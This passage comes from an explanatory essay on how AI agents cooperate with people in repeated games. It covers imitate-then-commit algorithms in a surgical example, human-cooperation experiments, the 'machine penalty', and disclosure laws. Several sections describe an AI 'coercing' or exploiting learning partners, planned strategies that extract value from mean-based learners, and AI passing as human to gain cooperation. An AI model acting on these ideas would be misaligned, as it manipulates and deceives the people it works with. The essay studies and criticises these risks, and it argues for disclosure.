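Algorithm 1 does not address the fact that two replies may be equally good for the partner but very different for the player who commits. Deng and colleagues shift the commitment slightly, so that the desired reply becomes strictly better for the partner. A partner with low regret then gives other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. A hospital might want this adjustment, because Algorithm 1 protects only the colleague's payoff, and a colleague indifferent between two paces could choose the one worse for the patient.

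The result also depends on having a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the committing player earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value. It proves a guarantee for larger groups, but relative to a different benchmark, in which the learners may coordinate their replies. The theorem therefore may not extend from a pair of surgeons to an AI that joins a team of three.

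### Whether low regret overall protects the later rounds

Consistency limits the partner's regret over all T rounds, but the partner's payoff under the commitment depends only on the last T − T̃ rounds. A partner who did very well in the first T̃ rounds can do badly afterwards and still have no regret overall.

For the colleague whose AI has committed to a balanced pace three times in four and a fast pace one time in four, the best reply in the remaining 80 operations is a balanced pace, which earns 440. The colleague earned 134 in the opening, while a balanced pace throughout would have earned 102, so they start the second phase 32 points ahead of the best single action. They could keep working cautiously for 32 more operations, losing a point each time, and still finish with no regret. Their average over the 80 operations would then be 5.1 instead of 5.5.

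Such a delay can arise naturally if the colleague is a *mean-based* learner, which Deng and colleagues define as one that nearly always chooses the action with the best total so far. Multiplicative weights, the safe strategy in the hospital model, is mean-based. By the end of the opening, working cautiously throughout would have earned 130 points and a balanced pace 102. Under the new commitment, the balanced pace catches up by one point per operation, so a mean-based colleague takes about 28 operations to change, which is longer than the imitation phase that caused the delay.

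A member of the hospital population who watched only for a breach of the convention might never change. A colleague who stayed cautious to the end would earn 4.5 per operation after the switch, but their regret on the rescaled payoffs would reach only about 10, well below the threshold of about 27.

Loftin and colleagues noticed the problem, and write in their 2024 proof that the partner is consistent over the full game, "not just the last" part of it. But their next step treats the later rounds as if no advantage carried over from the opening. The published bound has the same form, so it can be too low. Suppose two members alternate in perfect step between two equally good techniques, and the AI then commits to one technique. The partner can keep alternating without any regret for as many rounds as the opening lasted, even though it fails to match the AI in half of them. It still loses payoff,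 although the opening was perfect and every tolerance could be close to zero.

A simple repair is to count the tolerances ε₀ and δ₀ in full and add a term to the bound for the partner's head start, which is at most T̃/T. In the example with 100 rounds, this raises the bound from 0.295 to 0.35. The idea therefore still works if imitation takes up only a small part of the game, but if the AI imitated for half the game, the extra term could be as large as 0.5. The stronger assumption that the partner has low regret in the later rounds alone would also close the gap.

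### When needs change, or cooperation depends on give and take

The theorem assumes that a partner's type stays the same for the whole interaction. Suppose the AI commits to A after 20 of 100 rounds of the coordination game from the first section, and the payoffs swap after round 60, so that matching on B gives 2 and matching on A gives 1. Because the AI keeps playing A, the partner can do no better than play A too, and gets 1 instead of 2 in each of the last 40 rounds. An inexperienced surgeon who gains experience over 80 operations could face the same problem with an AI that never speeds up.

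An action in this game is a plan for a complete operation, so a committed AI can adapt during an operation. For example, an AI committed to working cautiously can still respond when a patient starts to bleed. But it no longer changes its plan from one operation to the next in response to its colleague.

Imitating again every so often would not reliably solve this. After a long commitment, the pair has a history that no two surgeons in the records produced, and an imitation policy is least reliable on such histories. The AI would do better to watch for signs that its partner's replies have changed, and ask when it sees them.

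Some cooperation exists only because each player responds to the other, and a player who commits to a fixed strategy stops responding. Suppose an AI and its partner play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. They both cooperate in 16 rounds and both defect in four, so each averages 1.8. The AI then commits to always cooperating with probability 0.8, or to always defecting with probability 0.2. If it commits to cooperating, a partner who wants the highest payoff will defect and get 3, while the AI gets 0. If it commits to defecting, both get 1. On average, the partner's payoff rises from 1.8 to 2.6 and the AI's falls from 1.8 to 0.2, so their combined payoff falls from 3.6 to 2.8.

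By the measure of altruistic regret, this is a success. That may be reasonable if the AI's payoff represents only its own convenience. If the payoff represents the patient's interests or the hospital's costs, the AI has given away something that belonged to others. In an operating theatre where each surgeon is tempted to leave the tiring work to the other, the committed AI could end up doing all of it.

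### Whether it is acceptable to "coerce" a partner

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that the AI tries to "coerce" (their quotation marks) its partner into a strategy that is good for the partner. The thesis uses blunter language, describing a "bully" strategy and having enough information to "manipulate the human into cooperating".

These words seem too strong for the surgeons' example. The AI makes no threat, the colleague can still choose any of the three paces, and the theorem measures success by the colleague's own payoff. Someone who always works cautiously is also easy to plan around. A commitment is milder than the grim triggers of the previous section because it contains no punishment.

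However, the colleague loses all influence over the AI after the switch. Until then, they could change what it did by changing their own pace. In the dispute over techniques, an AI that preferred A could commit to A from the start. The colleague's best reply would be to use A as well, for a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Altruistic regret would still be zero, because it compares the colleague's payoff with what they would get in the worst efficient equilibrium, which is also 1. A builder could therefore report zero regret for an AI that always gets the outcome it prefers.

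Whether this happens depends on how the AI chooses its commitment. Algorithm 1 picks a technique at random, with probability proportional to how often the pair used it. The scheme in the thesis chooses the strategy that earns the AI the most, given the partner's best reply, so it would choose A. The thesis acknowledges that a badly chosen game-theoretic definition of alignment could make language models manipulative.

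A strategy that changes over time can take much more from a partner than a fixed one. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) explains that in certain games a planned sequence of changes can beat the Stackelberg value against mean-based learners, by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) adds that such a plan may lead the learner into situations that a repeated commitment would never produce. In one result it cites, a seller extracts almost the entire value of the trade from a mean-based buyer. These plans exploit the delay before a learner notices that its past experience is no longer a good guide. An AI that switches once and then keeps the same strategy causes only one such delay, like the 28 operations the colleague needed to adjust.

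Deng and colleagues proved that this exploitation fails against a partner who learns with low *swap regret*, meaning that the partner would have gained little in hindsight by replacing every use of one action with another. But people do not choose their learning algorithm, so whoever designs the AI is responsible for limiting the exploitation.

The simplest safeguard is for the AI to say what it will do. The Stackelberg value already assumes a public announcement, and in the thesis's simplified model the person sees the AI's strategy before replying. A surgeon who was told that the AI would work at a balanced pace three times in four could switch at once instead of after 28 operations.

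The AI could also describe the possible commitments and let the colleague choose. In the worked example, the colleague would choose the cautious AI and earn 7 instead of 6.7. The random draw is needed only because the players in the model cannot talk and the AI does not know its partner's payoffs. An AI that can ask its partner does not need the draw and avoids most of the objection to coercion.

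### What a trial with people would need to measure

The published paper, its 2024 version and the paper on conversational assistants support imitate-then-commit with proofs, but none reports an experiment with people. The closest evidence from earlier sections is the Overcooked agent that blocked the onions until its human partners left them alone, which suggests that people adapt to an AI that persists. But that agent learned its behaviour by another method, and it aimed for a high team score rather than the best result for its partner.

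A useful trial would compare an AI that imitates throughout, one that switches to a fixed strategy without saying so, and one that announces the switch. A single score for the whole game would hide the problem with the later rounds, so the researchers would have to record the partner's payoff separately before and after the switch, and how many rounds the partner took to adjust. They would also need a group in which a person makes the same switch, to see whether partners object to the fixed strategy or to the machine.

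The games would have to be much longer than those in most cooperation experiments. If people adjust as slowly as the mean-based colleague, a trial that ended ten rounds after the switch would measure the losses from committing but none of the gains. Participants should also be able to stop working with the AI, as in the coin-collecting study by McKee and colleagues, because the theorem doesn't cover a partner who leaves.

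## How people cooperate with a partner they know to be an AI

To study how knowing that a partner is a machine affects cooperation, researchers have people play repeated games and vary what they tell the players about the partner. Many such experiments find a *machine penalty*, meaning that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be a person. Imitating human behavior may not remove this penalty, which can appear even when the machine behaves exactly as a person would.

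### The same partner under two labels

A partner labelled a bot usually also acts like one, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the label or the behavior. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the two by giving about half their participants false information about whether their partner was a bot. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which does not imitate people.

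| Actual partner | What participants heard | Participants | Their cooperation over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 170 | Declined as the game went on |
| Person | Bot | 180 | Lower, and also declined |
| Bot | Person | 160 | The highest, and roughly steady |
| Bot | Bot | 188 | Lower, and roughly steady |

Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with other people. But throughout the 50 rounds, they cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner labeled a bot. A bot that passed as a person therefore got more cooperation than a real person did, while a declared bot got less. Late in the game, the declared bot got as much cooperation as a real person, but only because cooperation between people had fallen by then.

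The label made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of the partner's earlier moves. In the study's regression, believing that the partner was human considerably raised the odds of cooperating in the second round, multiplying them by about 1.6. The partner's cooperation in the first round had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 2.7.

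The label lowered cooperation even among the 180 people who mistook a person for a bot. This result is especially informative because no imitation policy can act more like a person than a person does.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. They behaved much like participants who had not received the advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 among those playing with bots. But cooperative people may have earned more partly because their partners had cooperated first.

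### An imitator that people know to be one

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested something much closer to the AI surgeon. They had people play the prisoner's dilemma with each other, then used the records to build an imitator. For each new game, the imitator draws one of the recorded people at random and copies that person's choices. If the person cooperated three times out of four after a certain history, the imitator cooperates after that history with probability 0.75. If the person never faced that history, the imitator matches on the previous round alone, and if the person has no record for that either, it uses other people's choices.

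This is nearly the same as the policy in the hospital paper's Lemma 5.2, except that it falls back on similar situations instead of choosing at random. Blonski and colleagues also trained a second program, the optimiser, to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Before the first game, they told participants whether their partner would be a person, an algorithm that mimics people, or an algorithm that maximises its own profit.

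Each of the 1,847 participants played ten games. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of each game, leaving out the first three games as practice.

| Probability of another round | Average rounds per game | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimiser |
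|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator's rate of cooperation closely followed that of the people it copied, but people cooperated with it 11 to 23 percentage points less often than with each other. The gap tended to widen over the ten games, although the evidence is weak for the imitator. So familiarity did not close the gap during the experiment, which took half an hour or less.

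The penalty did not always hurt the participants. In the games with a continuation probability of 0.55, people averaged 64.5 points a round with the imitator and 61.4 with another person. The imitator averaged 47.1, because people more often defected while it cooperated. Altruistic regret counts only the human partner's payoff, so by that measure this imitator would look better than a person. But the two players together earned 112 points a round, compared with 123 for two people. In the longest games, people themselves earned less with the imitator than with each other.

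People may have a sensible reason to cooperate less with the imitator. The instructions did not say what happened to an algorithm's earnings, and participants usually assume in such cases that nobody receives them. Someone who cooperates with a person partly out of kindness would then lack that motive with the algorithm. In an operating theatre, a patient benefits when the surgeon cooperates with an AI, so the reduction in cooperation could be smaller. An experiment could test this explanation by paying the AI's earnings to a third person.

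### Signals instead of imitation

S++, the algorithm in the 2019 experiment, cooperates without using any records of how people play. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) continued the line of work that S++ comes from. S++ first uses the rules of the game to work out a set of strategies, which its designers call *experts*. Some experts follow a particular plan for sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Others follow such a plan without punishing, one limits its own losses, and one learns to predict the partner.

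S++ chooses between them by means of an *aspiration level*, α, the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It discards every expert that could not earn at least α, picks one of the rest and follows it for m rounds. Then it updates the aspiration level:

α ← λ^m · α + (1 − λ^m) · R

R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly α changes. Suppose mutual cooperation yields 3, but S++ has averaged only 1 over ten rounds. With λ = 0.95, its aspiration falls from 3 to about 2.2. More experts then qualify, including some that involve less than full cooperation.

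S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In a first study of four games, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues therefore added communication and called the result S# ("S sharp"). Before each round, players can send messages from a fixed list. S# announces its current expert's planned moves, and when it chooses a new expert, it favors one that fits the partner's latest proposal.

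In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. Exchanging messages doubled the proportion of rounds with mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. But its partners rated its messages as useful and judged it to be human about as often as they did real people.

Crandall and colleagues attribute much of the success of S# to its reliability. Once both players were cooperating, S# usually continued, and it usually did what it had announced, while many people did neither. A policy that accurately imitated people would also have broken promises, so a builder who wants cooperation may not want a perfect copy.

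Crandall and colleagues hid each partner's identity. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues revealed the machine, but their version could not send messages. So neither study tested whether a machine's messages still promote cooperation when people know they come from a machine.

### Whether conversation removes the penalty

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested this combination with a language model. In the laboratory, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, averaging about five rounds per game. Most played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. One group could not talk to it, a second could chat with it freely before each game, and a third could do so before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

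| Partner and conversation | Participants | Participants' rate of cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, none | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that cooperation seldom needed repairing after that, because GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating and rarely defected first. People who could talk cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a person. The eight-point difference in the AI's favour was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games.

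Some features of the design may have favoured the AI. People had two minutes to chat with it before each round, to allow for the model's slow replies, but only 40 seconds to chat with another person. The two groups that could chat with the AI were in Lancaster, while the other two were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect the location to make no difference because the student populations and procedures were similar, but the main comparisons all depend on that assumption. The effect of talking is so large that location is unlikely to explain all of it.

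It is less clear whether people imposed a machine penalty on GPT-5.2 when they could not talk to it, because the experiment had no group of people who played each other without talking. Anwar and Georgalos compare the 49% rate with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that used the same payoffs, where pairs of people who could not talk cooperated 26% of the time. But in that experiment the players' actions were sometimes misreported, which made cooperation riskier, so we can learn little about the effect of the partner's identity by comparing the two rates.

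The paper also reports that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half their threats. The figures behind this claim mostly describe the AI, because they combine both speakers' messages and people rarely stated conditions. Before games with the AI, for example, people made only about 23 of the 441 promises to cooperate if the partner cooperated. The figures better support the conclusion that the AI nearly always kept its promises to cooperate, which may help explain why one conversation was enough.

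Anwar and Georgalos cite other recent studies with similar results. Three papers from 2025 found that people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI. Niszczota and colleagues found in the same year that communication increased cooperation with language models in single-round games. Language models can apparently avoid much of the machine penalty, but the ability to reach an agreement in words seems to matter more than the kind of machine. In the silent group, people defected in half the rounds even though GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games.

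### Whether people reply in their own interest

A short imitation phase followed by a fixed strategy works only if people keep choosing good replies once they can tell their partner is a machine. People's behaviour towards the optimiser suggests that they do, though they took time to adjust. When the probability of another round was 0.40 or 0.55, the optimiser never opened with cooperation. More than half the participants cooperated at the start of their first game with it, but by the tenth game hardly any did.

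People also follow a theory of self-interested play more closely when they face a machine. The theory gives a threshold for the probability of another round, above which cooperation is worth the risk of a partner who defects:

δ* = (g + l) / (1 + g + l)

The gain from defecting on someone who cooperates is g, and the loss from cooperating alone is l, each divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the experiment by Blonski and colleagues, each player got 90 points for mutual cooperation and 40 for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator got 120, and the cooperator got 0. So g is 30/50, l is 40/50, and the threshold is 0.58.

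If everyone followed the theory, first-round cooperation would jump from 0% to 100% at that point. Between people, it rose by 29 percentage points from the two shorter kinds of game to the longest. It rose by 37 points with the imitator, which is not significantly different from the rise between people, and by 48 points with the optimiser, which is significantly different. People cooperate with each other even when the theory predicts they won't, and they seem to extend less of this goodwill to a machine.

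A generous machine may score lower than its human partners as a result. In the longest games, the optimiser always opened by cooperating, but people cooperated in return only 57% of the time. They averaged 87 points a round, while the optimiser averaged 56. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. This suggests that reassuring people about the AI's intentions would not be enough, because they already expected it to cooperate and exploited it anyway.

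Exploiting a partner does not always earn more than cooperating. Without conversation, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate, using a statistical model, that 40% of participants always defected. In each round of their game, a player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection, and 37 for defecting on a cooperator. With an average of five rounds, someone who always cooperated with a tit-for-tat player would expect 5 × 30 = 150 points, while someone who always defected would expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105.

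Those participants were still consistent by the hospital theory's definition, because someone who always defects has no external regret. People improved with practice. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. For a builder, assuming that partners will respond sensibly looks reasonable over many games but risky over a few.

### Finding out partway through

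In all these experiments, participants were told about their partner before the first round. *When Trust Collides* (2025) did the same, introducing partners in a prisoner's dilemma as a person, a rule-based AI or a language model. Someone who discovers in round 30 that their partner is an AI is in a different position, because they have already played many rounds with it.

That experience could help the AI if it has cooperated well. But the partner may also feel deceived, as the Reddit users did when they learned about the secret experiment on their forum. We can't learn which reaction would be stronger from experiments that label the partner at the start. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who knew about the bot from the start did not overcome their bias, even after many rounds of good behaviour from the bot. But those people knew that every move was a bot's, whereas someone who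 learns the truth later has at first taken the moves for a person's. The week-long texting study doesn't answer the question either, because it revealed the AI only after the conversations ended.

An experiment on this question could have everyone play 60 rounds with the same AI. One group would be told at the start that their partner is an AI, another after round 30 and a third at the end. A further group would need an unrelated announcement after round 30, since any interruption might disturb cooperation. The experiment could also compare people who are told by the AI itself with people who work it out for themselves, because only those who work it out have direct evidence that the AI would have continued to conceal it.

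### What the demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations come from people who believe they are interacting with other people, so even a perfect imitator can meet unfamiliar histories once its partner knows it is an AI. The results of Blonski and colleagues can be used to estimate the size of this effect.

Three kinds of history are involved. P stands for the probabilities of histories between two people, Q for those between the AI and a partner who treats it as a person, and Q′ for those between the AI and a partner who knows what it is. The total variation distances between them satisfy

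distance(P, Q′) ≤ distance(P, Q) + distance(Q, Q′)

More demonstrations reduce only the first term on the right, the imitation error in Lemma 5.2. The second term comes from the partner's knowledge.

The difference can be large from the first round. When the probability of another round was 0.85, people cooperated in the first round 76.6% of the time with each other and 65.3% of the time with the imitator. The distance between complete histories must therefore be at least 0.113, even for a perfect imitator. In the games with a probability of 0.55, the minimum is 0.227. In both cases, the label causes a larger difference in a single move than the 0.1 that the numerical examples in earlier sections tolerated as imitation error over a whole imitation phase. These estimates come from one game among strangers, and a hospital's figures could be quite different.

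The effect can also last beyond the imitation phase. An AI that imitates and then commits bases its permanent strategy on what the pair did in the opening rounds. If the partner defects more in those rounds because of the label, the AI will defect more in return and become more likely to commit to defecting permanently. Similarly, in the 2019 experiment, S++'s aspiration level fell further with people who knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to attempt full cooperation.

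One remedy is to collect records of how people treat a partner they believe is a machine. The condition in which people mistook a person for a bot contains such data, including how the human partner responded. But a hospital would have to deceive its staff to collect more this way. It could instead use DAgger with an AI that staff know is an AI, though this would give up the main advantage of learning from people alone, which is that the AI can learn before it has worked with anyone.

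### Whether concealment could be justified

The 2019 results raise the question of whether machines should be allowed to hide what they are for the sake of better cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with the machines could decide this. But people can't consent case by case, because a machine that asks permission to pass as a person reveals that it is a machine. They would have to accept concealment in advance, as a general policy.

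They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, so that the jury does not know who is playing. They also point out that the comparison is weak because a screen makes the choice of musicians fairer as well as better, while hiding a machine's identity improves efficiency but may harm people's dignity. Commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped for "a right to know in most situations", and at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm, as surgery clearly could.

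Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. The main exception is for cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The AI surgeon would probably fall under that exception, but an assistant that writes messages to Alice's colleagues might not.

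California's rules are narrower. A law passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A second law, from 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are built to meet a user's social needs. Their operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. By default, operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Neither law would cover most AI colleagues.

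### Copying the conventions without the identity

An AI can use what it has learned from people without pretending to be human. In the hospital, it would tell its colleague that it is an AI, then follow the surgeons' conventions about how to plan an operation, when to change pace and what a change of pace means. It would not invent a career or claim to be tired after a night shift. The theory allows this because authentication in the hospital model tests whether a colleague follows the conventions, not whether the colleague is human.

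A builder still needs human records for this, because AI systems that learn only from each other can develop conventions that people don't share. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with pairs of simple learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People who cooperated mostly used tit-for-tat or a grim trigger. The algorithms also used tit-for-tat, but often learned a rule that people rarely follow, which is to cooperate after any round in which both players made the same choice. Some learned to cooperate only after both had defected, so a pair following this rule alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This second rule disappeared when the algorithms changed partners within larger groups, so training with many partners may help, though it isn't guaranteed to produce the customs of a particular hospital.

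Some conventions would have to change. The surgeons' handshake reveals years of practice, which an AI doesn't have, so it would have no clear meaning coming from an AI. The AI could instead say which paces it can handle and ask which one its colleague prefers. The experiment with GPT-5.2 suggests that one such conversation before the work begins could help a lot. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that cooperation in their experiment required an agreed rule and an AI that kept to it, but did not require humanlike cues or emotional language.

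An openly declared AI can also be more reliable than the people it learned from. The imitator in the experiment by Blonski and colleagues had to defect whenever the person it was copying would have defected. A declared AI could copy only the conventions and leave out such lapses, as S# did, with no risk that unusual reliability would reveal it to be an AI.

The main drawback is the machine penalty, the loss of cooperation when people know their partner is a machine. It was about ten points in the 2019 experiment and up to 23 with the declared imitator, although neither machine could talk. A builder should therefore expect this loss wherever the AI and its partner have no time to talk, such as during an emergency. Colleagues may also decide that their conventions do not apply to machines. The AI would then fail authentication before its first move, however well it imitated them.

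People may also become too accommodating. Among those who chatted before every round, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Tit-for-tat, the most common strategy with a person, did not appear with the AI. These estimates are uncertain because people can retaliate only after a defection, and only 16% of rounds with this AI followed one. If the pattern is real, people were less willing to push back against an AI than against a person, which in an operating theatre could leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

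Disclosure makes the AI's errors easier to repair, although its imitation can still drift over a long collaboration. An AI that has disclosed what it is can ask how surgeons usually handle a situation without risking the exposure it would face if it were passing as a surgeon.
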